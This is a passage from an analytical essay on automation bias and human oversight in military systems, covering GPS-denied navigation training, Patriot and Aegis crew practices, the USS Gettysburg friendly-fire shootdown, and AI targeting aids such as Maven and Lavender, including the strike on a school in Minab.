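Units do not regain a skill as soon as the school starts teaching it again. In his thesis, *Do the U.S. Field Artillery's Current Doctrine, Training, And Leadership/Education Domains Allow*, Blackman (2020), an Army major, recalls that many of the units he had coached in exercises struggled once a digital system failed. He also found no agreed standard of proficiency for working without one. He may have judged the units harshly, because he had spent his career on a howitzer designed without digital controls. But many of their soldiers would have trained during the decade when the school played down the charts.

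### What the war in Ukraine has changed

Russian jamming has since extended the worry from gunners to anyone who uses GPS. The Czech news report *Polské komando vytřelo zrak Američanům. K vítězství zvolilo neobvyklou taktiku* (Aktuálně.cz) says the British Army's magazine *Soldier* told troops in August 2025 that GPS might not work within 50 kilometres of the front and that they had to master map and compass. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the US Army, which expects that soldiers may lose both GPS and radio, is renewing its emphasis on the same skills.

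NATO based its Deep Strike exercise on Ukrainian experience. Polish special forces crossed about 100 kilometres of forest and farmland in Germany without radios or satellite navigation, while American paratroopers hunted them with drones and dogs. They then launched a drone with a dummy charge at a simulated jamming station. TechRadar's *Polish Elite troops went 'low-tech' to evade drones* notes that electronic equipment can reveal its user's position, so the Poles had a reason to leave it behind even if it worked. Because they were a picked team, their success is weak evidence that ordinary infantry could do the same.

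Most of this training teaches soldiers to work without the machine, but not to doubt it while it is running. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should "fail obviously", as a jammed GPS receiver does when it shows no position. A receiver that has accepted a false signal shows a believable position in the wrong place. Switching GPS off rehearses only the first kind of failure. To rehearse the second, an instructor would have to give some patrols a receiver that is two kilometres out, without telling them, and see which patrols notice that the hill in front of them is not on the screen.

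### Paying for practice

Armed forces dropped these skills to save time, and other training still competes for it. The same year the US Army returned to maps and compasses, *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reported a demand for more training with drones and other uncrewed equipment.

The training also has to be repeated, because four months without practice is enough for the reasoning skills to decline. Aviation regulators allow for this. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. A midshipman who hears three hours of theory at the academy and never uses it will probably remember very little of it as an officer at sea.

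Practice adds the least time and expense when crews do it during work they already have to do. The Navy now orders ships to practise celestial navigation whenever they cross open ocean, which needs no extra days at sea. A fire-direction centre could work every tenth practice mission on the chart before looking at the computer's answer. If it handled 200 practice missions a year, it would get 20 comparisons, and each disagreement would teach the soldiers something about the computer or their own chart work.

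Convenient practice can leave out the skills pilots need when the system is off. Eleven of the 16 airline pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the computer's steering guidance on, while only two practised with the guidance off as well. With the guidance on, pilots practise handling the controls, but the computer still works out how to steer. During broken-off landings in the simulator, pilots using the guidance while the computer controlled the engines missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32. They missed it twice when flying without either aid.

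Manual fire direction can also put other people at risk. Blackman accepts that digital fire direction is faster and more accurate, and the Army came to rely on it partly to avoid killing civilians. A battery working from charts may therefore need to keep its fire further from houses and friendly troops than one using a computer.

### When the task is too fast for anyone

A ballistic missile would land before anyone could calculate its interception by hand, so a manual fallback for that calculation would be useless. Bainbridge agrees. Where a process can fail within seconds, as in a nuclear reactor, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. An army under missile attack can hardly decide against building a defence on those grounds, because the missiles will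 arrive anyway. It can, however, buy a second battery to cover the same area, which is a better backup than a manual mode.

Patriot's failures in 2003 began with misidentified radar tracks. Air-defence crews had identified tracks themselves for decades before the Army let some of the skills decline. A crew can't make that judgement from scratch in ten seconds, but ten seconds may be enough if it already knows what is in the sky.

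Operators who came in half an hour early were acquiring that kind of knowledge. A Patriot crew could acquire it by keeping its own plot of friendly aircraft and their return times. The crew would then expect a jet on a return route before the computer labelled it a missile. Keeping the plot might also help with boredom, since Bainbridge observes that people notice odd behaviour in the things they handle as part of their work. The crew would need someone to send it the flight times, but the battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment.

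## Staffing and organising crews so that someone objects

A crew that knows which friendly jets are due back has the knowledge to stop a mistaken shot. But the person who notices the mistake is often not the one who gives the order to fire, and has to speak up and convince that person in time. Whether this happens depends on how many people watch the screens, how long they have worked together, and whether their seniors are used to listening.

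The US Army and Navy staffed and organised their crews differently for two similar air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Before the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in December 2024, the Navy's approach seemed the better protection against overtrust.

### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

In a 2024 study published a month before that shootdown, Kahn and colleagues argue that Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things without human help. They conclude that the services' doctrine and training shaped how far crews deferred to the machine.

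| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode, on or off | Separate rules for querying IFF, assigning identities and deleting false tracks |
| Automatic firing | Available, and an operator can stop it | Available, and an operator can stop it |
| Official preference | Army guidance of 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine prefer decisions by people |
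| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the system's answer | Several officers and enlisted sailors take part, and can do the work by hand even in an automatic mode |

The study does not compare the crews' ranks or how long they stay in post. Hawley provides some of this information for the Army, reporting that it lowered the experience of Patriot crews after 1991 and still moved operators on before they became proficient. Without the same facts about Aegis crews, it is hard to know whether sailors questioned the system because of Navy doctrine or because they had done the job for longer.

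Differences between the two machines also weaken the argument. An Aegis crew can let the computer query aircraft in one area while sailors continue to assign the identities themselves. Patriot's all-or-none automatic mode offers hardly any such choices. The Navy's apparent advantage in organisation may therefore be partly an advantage in equipment, because a crew can share work with a machine only where the design allows it.

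The missions differ as well. Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute at most to decide, while the *Vincennes* tracked the Iranian airliner for seven minutes, long enough for several people to discuss it. A cruiser can also spare more people for the task than a missile battery can. These differences may partly explain why the Navy involved more sailors in each decision.

The Navy's doctrine is also less sceptical than it first appears. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual which warns that IFF equipment may well be faulty and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, however, the manual tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy, so a crew who followed it would fire despite doubting the equipment. The manual also urges sailors to train until their actions become "almost second nature", which sounds rather like the drills that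 the Army's inquiry criticised in Patriot training.

Kahn and colleagues have one strong piece of evidence that habits matter more than settings. They report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved engaging a misidentified track. To isolate the effect of organisation, though, the Army would have to vary it alone. It could give half of forty Patriot crews an extra officer whose only job is to identify each track, then plant the same false tracks for all forty, keeping the equipment, threats and time available the same.

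### Whether an organisation can stay wary

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with remarkably few accidents. Hawley, following the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, calls them high-reliability organisations and gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples. On this theory, they share a habit of "intelligent wariness". Their people notice details and treat a small error as the possible start of a large one.

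Hawley judged that Patriot units did not belong on the list in either 2003 or 2017. He gives three reasons at different points in his account. An army that tells its crews to trust a system without question discourages them from being wary of it. Operators who change jobs quickly don't learn what normal operation looks like, so they are unlikely to notice when something is slightly off. And a unit that treats success in set drills as proof of readiness stops looking for what it can't do.

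He doubts that the problem is easy to fix. Several of the successful organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent organisations. A Patriot battalion would find that hard, because the Army decides who serves in it and when they leave.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued in his theory of "normal accidents" that some systems have so many parts, interacting in so many unexpected ways, that a combination of failures will eventually get past every safeguard. Hawley agrees that mistakes like the Patriot shootdowns will always be possible, but he still asks armies to behave more like high-reliability organisations.

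The two positions can both be right, because one concerns how often accidents happen and the other whether they ever will. Suppose the chance of a friendly-fire accident is 2 per cent on each deployment (an invented figure). Over 50 deployments, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent, so Perrow's pessimism is justified. If a better-run force cuts the risk on each deployment to 0.2 per cent, the chance over 50 deployments falls to about 10 per cent, so most such forces would have no accident.

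Both theories are hard to test, however. If a high-reliability organisation has an accident, its admirers can say it had stopped being wary, and Perrow's followers can say that a complex system with no accidents for decades has been lucky so far.

Carriers are a standard example of high reliability, yet the USS *Harry S. Truman*, which the *Gettysburg* was escorting in December 2024, lost two more jets within nine days the following spring. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) summarises the Navy's findings. One jet rolled out of the hangar when its brakes failed as the ship turned sharply, and nobody had warned the sailors moving the jet about the turn. The other crashed because a cable meant to stop it on landing broke. Sailors had assembled the arresting gear wrongly that morning, and the one responsible for checking it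 had probably not looked.

Investigators blamed the second loss partly on tired people who cut corners and did not understand how the equipment worked. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes a senior official who said the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea. A carrier's crew evidently can't stay wary with too little sleep and too few people, and the same is presumably true of a missile crew.

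### Adding a second person

The simplest way to get an objection is to put another person at the screen. In Skitka's 1999 experiment, students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce and followed 65 per cent of its wrong advice. If two such students worked together, erred independently and always acted on each other's doubts, the pair would miss only 17 per cent of the unannounced events (0.41 × 0.41) and follow 42 per cent of the wrong advice (0.65 × 0.65).

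*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and found no such improvement. The crews were as likely as the solo participants to miss an event that the aid had not announced and to follow its advice when other information contradicted it.

Two people watching the same display do not give independent confirmation, and each may check less because the other is there. The result does not show which of these mattered, but either would explain why adding a second person helped so little. It suggests giving the second person different evidence, or at least the separate task of looking for reasons not to fire.

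The same experiment varied the instructions that participants received. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because wrong advice gives a trained person something to suspect, while nothing prompts suspicion when the machine gives no alert.

Commanders might also try to make each person answerable for checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this on airline pilots in simulated flights in their 1998 study, *Automation Bias*. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

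Careful pilots may both feel responsible and check more, without one causing the other, so armed forces should not assume that instilling a sense of responsibility is enough. The researchers also found the pattern only when they re-examined results that had not shown the effect they had tested for. Wilkins, in a later thesis, cites more encouraging research by Skitka and colleagues, in which accountability improved performance, but notes that accountability between people and machines has been little studied.

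The pilots also tended to remember seeing signs they had expected but that had not been there, much as sailors on the *Vincennes* remembered a dive that the tapes do not show. An officer who relies on people's own recollections to hold them to account may therefore punish or excuse the wrong person.

After a series of accidents in which the crew was at fault, airlines concentrated on getting crew members to speak to one another. They adopted crew resource management, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe as a way to make sure pilots draw on their teammates' opinions and particular abilities. The US Navy similarly expects sailors to give "forceful backup", which means challenging a mistake and pressing the point until someone corrects it.

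### The shootdown by the Gettysburg

According to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the *Gettysburg* was the first ship of her class to go through a deep modernisation, which included her air-defence equipment. She ran air defence for the *Truman*'s strike group, the ships and aircraft that travel and fight with the carrier, but she had been with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days.

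The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation, published with heavy redactions in December 2025. The cruiser rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning the air strikes that the carrier launched on 21 December against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. One member of the strike group told investigators that he would have liked more than the two days of joint practice they had had earlier, according to Air Force Times, because they had to complete each item and move on, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

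The strike aircraft took off at about 5 p.m. GMT. From about 6 until just after 9, the ship was without Link 16, the data link through which American ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis hit back with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy had expected, and commanders also told some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who raised his concern with his superiors.

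Several things then went wrong close together. The watch in the cruiser's control room changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship cut back her radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it had trouble with its own radar. Some radio messages went unanswered, and people on the *Gettysburg* came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

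Two F/A-18s were still approaching the carrier, and they appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The cruiser's crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it at 11.25 p.m. The jet's two crew ejected just before the missile hit, and both survived. About a minute later the ship fired at the second jet, whose pilot switched on his afterburners and saw the missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind him. The cruiser's crew also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

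### Who knew, and what became of it

The investigation's central finding, as Task & Purpose quotes it, is that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They failed to give the forceful backup the Navy had trained and certified them to provide.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote in February 2025, before the Navy released its findings, and relied partly on unnamed sources. His details are therefore less reliable than the Navy's, but they fit the official conclusion well.

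| Who | What they knew | What became of it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailors who had seen the IFF faults | The system was unreliable | The watch on duty did not know that it had failed | The War Zone |
| An identification operator on the cruiser | The jet had given a valid IFF reply | The ship lost the jet during the helicopter landing, and someone labelled it a missile when it reappeared | Station HYPO |
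| Another operator on the cruiser | The radar signals came from a friendly jet | He reported it by pressing a button, and the report stuck in the computer | Station HYPO |
| A woman on the carrier | The jet was friendly | She said so on the air-defence radio circuit but did not persist | Station HYPO |
| The strike group's legal officer | The supposed missile had a friendly symbol | The news spread, but no order to stop firing followed for almost five minutes | Air Force Times |

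The experiments on crews support including people with different evidence. If Eyer is right, the ship already had two such operators but no way of making sure that the captain heard them. A spoken warning might have reached him where the button did not, though the woman's spoken warning also failed. In a noisy control room under attack, a crew probably needs a fixed word that stops everything until someone answers it. The Navy had one for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Air Force Times reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

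Five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, but the two launches were only about a minute apart. The first jet was lost before anyone outside the ship could have reacted to the first launch, so saving it would have required someone to speak up before the captain decided to fire. The investigation found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second launch, which he would have had about a minute to do. A faster order could certainly have protected the third jet, which the cruiser was still treating as a target.

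The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists weak backup on the cruiser *Gettysburg* alongside a lack of joint training and cohesion across the group. These are probably connected, because it is easier to contradict an officer whose voice and habits you know, and the people on the *Truman* had barely worked with those on the *Gettysburg*. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, took some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

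The investigation still put most of the blame on the captain. It found that he had low awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. That standard is hard on him, since much of the information had not reached him. But the investigators also thought he could have known about the faults in his equipment and the weaknesses of his crew, and reduced them. That criticism is fair, because he had weeks to do so.

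The Navy has withheld the names of those it disciplined and their penalties. Eyer complains that it habitually sacrifices one captain so that nobody asks about the wider causes. The published findings are broader than he feared. But because the penalties are secret, other crews can't learn whether the Navy punishes people who stayed silent or only the person who gave the order.

### How far this was overtrust

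Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. One of the causes they identified, quoted in Air Force Times, was an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

The *Gettysburg*'s systems had been failing for weeks, so the usual explanation for overtrust, a long run of correct results, doesn't fit. According to one account of the investigation, relayed in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), her identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Anyone who knew that had good reason to doubt a missing IFF reply. But crew members who had seen the equipment fail did not pass this on at the change of watch, so the operators trusted it.

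Aegis failed to mark the jets as friendly, and the crew took the missing mark as a sign of an enemy. The published accounts don't suggest that Aegis advised the crew to fire. The crew's mistake is closer to an omission error than to the commission errors of the Patriot crews, who acted on a false missile symbol. Eyer adds that while the group was under attack, its ships had to shoot at anything not positively identified as friendly. If the IFF system is broken, a crew following such a rule exactly could kill any returning pilot.

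Overtrust was part of the cause, but so were confusion about which aircraft were still in the air, the gap in radar coverage and the rule for unknown tracks. A sceptical crew that did not know its IFF was broken might also have fired.

That affects the choice of remedy. Skitka and her colleagues found that training about automation bias did not reduce omission errors, so training to doubt the machine may help an Aegis crew less than a Patriot crew. A firing rule that changes with the state of the equipment looks more promising. When IFF or the data link is down, for example, the ship could be required to ask the carrier by voice which aircraft are still out before firing at an unknown track near the landing route. This would take several seconds, which the captain might not have if a real cruise missile were on the way, but he would at least know that he was firing without a working check.

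### The repairs, and Aegis as an example

Navy officials told The War Zone that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 initiatives in its combat training. The IFF fault affected other kinds of ship as well as cruisers. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting by then, so the same failure could presumably have happened on another of them.

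Eyer's account implies a simpler remedy, which is to warn crews about known faults. He claims that the software reached the *Gettysburg* with known faults that held up three kinds of message, including IFF replies, and that nobody told the crew. Engineers can't remove every fault before delivery, but if his claim is right, they could have sent a list of the serious ones, and the captain could have planned around them.

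The sum of money and the number of initiatives measure effort, not whether a sailor on the *Gettysburg* would now stop a captain from firing. The Navy could test that in an exercise by disabling a ship's IFF just before the watch changes, sending a friendly aircraft home late, and measuring how long the captain takes to learn of each. Repeating the test with crews who had spent seven days with their strike group and crews who had spent thirty would show how much the extra time together helps.

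Although Aegis has served as the good example, Kahn and colleagues never claimed that the Navy's approach was safe. They cited the *Vincennes* as evidence against it and concluded that organisations can fail whether they favour the machine or the person. The *Gettysburg* incident supports that conclusion. It is harder to reconcile with the hope that crews will catch errors simply because the Navy leaves the decision to people. That night the captain was in charge and several operators were involved in identifying the tracks, much as Navy doctrine intended.

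One destroyed jet doesn't rule out that the Navy's crews are better than the Army's. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and the ships must have watched many friendly aircraft come and go in that time. A rough rate of losses per sortie exists for Patriot in 2003, but the published accounts of the Red Sea fighting don't give the number of friendly flights needed to calculate one. They also don't count the times a sailor objected and the captain held his fire.

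## How AI decision aids have been used in war, and what is known of overtrust in them

A ship's captain has little time to act when a missile is approaching. Staff reviewing a list of buildings to bomb usually face no such threat, and could often wait a day for better evidence. Their deadline depends on how many targets their commanders want to hit. AI-enabled aids can propose targets much faster than people can check them, so commanders must choose between hitting fewer targets and checking each one less thoroughly.

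Evidence about how staff use these aids is thinner than the evidence on Patriot or the *Vincennes*. Most of it comes from unnamed soldiers and officials who have talked to journalists.

### From sensor data to a strike

The best-documented aid is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US armed forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources of data. A computer-vision model searches satellite or drone pictures and draws a yellow box around anything it classifies as a possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. Staff check that the object is a lawful target and rank it against others. Another algorithm compares distance, fuel and time to strike, and proposes which aircraft or unit should attack. The request to attack goes up the chain of command for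 approval. After the strike, analysts use the same system to assess the damage.

People therefore review the label, the choice of target and the strike, but they do not all see the same evidence. The analyst looks at the picture, while the commander may see only an entry in a list and has to go back to the picture or the intelligence file to check it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that a typical entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. They argue that the system has already shaped the decision by the time a person authorises force. This is convincing, because a commander can reject an entry but can't easily tell what the list has left out.

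Maven also includes a large language model, so far Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also helps to rank targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. If so, a lawyer who relies on the draft does not independently confirm the target, since the same system proposed it and wrote the case for hitting it.

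### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports the most quoted figure about Maven. In a series of live-fire exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell that had over 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison concerns efficiency, so it does not show whether 20 people would catch as many errors as 2,000.

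Much of the work that Maven replaced was drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that loose estimate held for the cell of 2003, its 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 people analysing full time. Twenty people who only analysed data would do a third as much, so analysis would have fallen by about two-thirds while the headcount fell by 99 per cent.

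The Army would quickly use up that time if it met its goals. Probasco reports that its leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people made all of them, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven's image recognition was about 60 per cent accurate, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer models may do better. Soldiers in the exercises noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm worse, and asked the developers to improve it.

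Ukrainian drone makers have had similar failures in combat. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet leaves the final decision to a person, according to UNDEF's reprint of the article, *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*. These companies are describing their own products, and their statements do not show how often pilots follow a wrong suggestion. But a pilot who sees the aid miss targets has good reason to keep looking. Overtrust is more likely when the error is not visible on the screen, such as when a clear picture of a building has an outdated label.

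### Lavender, Gospel and the length of a review

Israel has used two AI-enabled aids in Gaza that raise the problem of overtrust. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reports that Gospel marks buildings and structures, while Lavender marks people. Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, as does changing phone numbers often.

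In April 2024 the site published the testimony of unnamed intelligence officers. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for each name. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man. The site also put Lavender's error rate at 10 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

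The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that the output is only advisory and that people make the decisions. The Conversation quotes the IDF's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. Both accounts could be accurate, because the IDF was stating a rule and the officers were describing what they did.

Later reporting gave a more mixed picture. For *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation, Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the systems. According to the version reprinted by the NZ Herald, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. The IDF had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a name from Lavender, but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes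 attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in their West Point study, where they write that the first reports, of reviews lasting seconds, were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The investigation supports them on the importance of commanders' rules, but it also repeats the claim that some targets got almost no review. Procedures may have varied, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that they are believed to differ between sectors and commanders.

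Checking that a target is male uses evidence separate from the score, but it catches very few errors. Suppose Lavender lists 1,000 people and 100 of them, including 20 women, are not militants. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

### Automation bias or an order

An outside observer cannot tell whether an analyst who approves a wrong name in 20 seconds is showing automation bias or doing what a commander asked.

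| Situation | Why the wrong name gets through | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst has an hour and the full file but accepts the score without opening it | Automation bias | The analyst's habits, or the display |
| An analyst has orders to check only that the target is male | The commander's rule | The rule |
| An analyst wants to open the file but has 200 names to clear by morning | Workload | The number of analysts or targets |
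| A commander reads a report that does not say software produced the finding | Missing information | The report |

The officers' testimony mostly fits the second row. Training those analysts to question Lavender would have achieved little if their orders did not require them to check further.

Commanders may themselves have overtrusted Lavender when they wrote the rules. But if they knew that about one name in ten was wrong and approved the lists anyway, they had judged its reliability correctly and accepted the deaths that would follow. How many mistaken deaths to accept is a legal and moral question, and better knowledge of the software would not settle it.

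The workload was heavy. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day. But workload alone may not explain the shortest reviews. The NZ Herald's text describes about 300 soldiers working around the clock in the targeting centre, and quotes a historian's estimate that the IDF hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. If 100 soldiers were on duty at a time and half vetted targets, each target could have had about 25 minutes of someone's attention. These figures are rough, and analysts must also have vetted targets that were never attacked, but they suggest that the army had some choice in how long reviews took.

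The last row of the table comes from the same investigation. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders could not tell from the daily reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official said that everything "was treated as the same", and doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew the difference. A commander who doesn't know the source of a finding can't adjust his trust to it. The officers on the *Vincennes* had a similar problem when a sailor's guess, "F-14", appeared on the same screens as the radar data.

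Some of the unit's leaders had reason to want the sources kept apart, because an internal audit found that software for processing Arabic was less accurate than a human officer and missed some slang. The IDF maintains that its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check this.

### The school at Minab

The United States began its war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as they could have hit before they had it. Defense One (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited AI with doing hours or days of planners' work in seconds. American policy still required people to select every target.

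That morning two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

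The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

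The officials said that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. A person familiar with the work said that after the strike the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. So Maven probably could not flag inconsistencies reliably, if at all, when the staff were counting on it to do so.

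If the officials are right, this was an omission error, because the staff took the lack of a warning to mean the data was sound, although nobody had established that the software would warn them. Sailors in the *Gettysburg* case similarly drew a conclusion from a missing IFF reply without knowing that the equipment was faulty.

The evidence for the outdated data is stronger than that for overtrust. The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks, from its own sources, that old targeting data might have caused the strike, and Military Times describes a similar report by CNN. The claim about Maven comes from officials cited by Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeat Bloomberg's report rather than independently confirming it.

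In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted former military officials who pointed to outdated data that people had fed into Maven. Their explanation is compatible with the other account, though it sounds like the opposite, because people failed to update the database and apparently also trusted software to detect that it was out of date.

Nothing published so far shows that an AI system chose the school in Minab as a target on its own, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in the strike.

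### Whether the strike would have happened without Maven

Planners working by hand from the same database would have found the same false entry. Defense One argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to choose targets, and that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. Haste may well explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last days before the war, but it can't explain why the entry was wrong, since the armed forces had most of a decade to correct it.

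An old error in the data also does harm sooner when a force strikes faster. Suppose that one database entry in 1,000 lists as a military site a building that has since become a school. A force that hits 1,000 targets a day will on average strike one such building on the first day. A force that hits 100 a day with the same data will take ten days on average, which gives it longer to find the error.

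Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut roughly 90 per cent of the staff from several Pentagon teams that worked to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts, but reviewers would at least have asked who was living or working at the site, which was not the question the targeting staff were asking.

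Little is on the official record. In March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Egypt Independent reports that a general from outside the command submitted a first version of the inquiry in April and that the command kept it. By October Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times. Late that month the Pentagon had still not named a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic.

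Without waiting for the report, United Nations investigators found that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure was worse than negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. These findings do not establish how far anyone trusted Maven.

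### What officers say about AI

Researchers can also use surveys to study overtrust without access to secret operations. Kahn and colleagues summarise research by Lushenko, some of it with Sparrow, which found that the military people studied trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

That is mildly reassuring, but it concerns opinions, which did not predict behaviour well in the experiments with students and airline pilots. An officer may sincerely tell a researcher that people should verify every target, then approve a long list in a few minutes because the attack starts in the morning.

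Experiments that record behaviour have not yet filled the gap. The West Point study of 2025 tested cadets, who were not yet officers, on pictures of aircraft. The cadets did not have to find an outdated entry among hundreds of correct ones, which is closer to what the staff at Central Command needed to do. Researchers could give serving targeting teams the same 300 targets, including ten sites that had changed use, and have half the teams work with Maven and half with the older tools. Comparing how many of the ten each group caught would show whether Maven makes such errors harder to notice. Researchers could also tell some of the teams that the software does not check the age of its data, to see whether a plain warning is enough.

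Some evidence from real operations may already exist. Maven carries each request through its approval steps digitally, so its records might show who opened the file on the school and how long they spent on it. Investigators of the *Vincennes* had similar recordings for most of the crew and published their findings within two months.

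## Adapting the older safeguards to AI decision aids

Maven's records might eventually show how long people spent checking a target, but armed forces already using such aids have to choose their safeguards now. Most of the available evidence comes from machines that worked quite differently.

### What differs from rule-based systems

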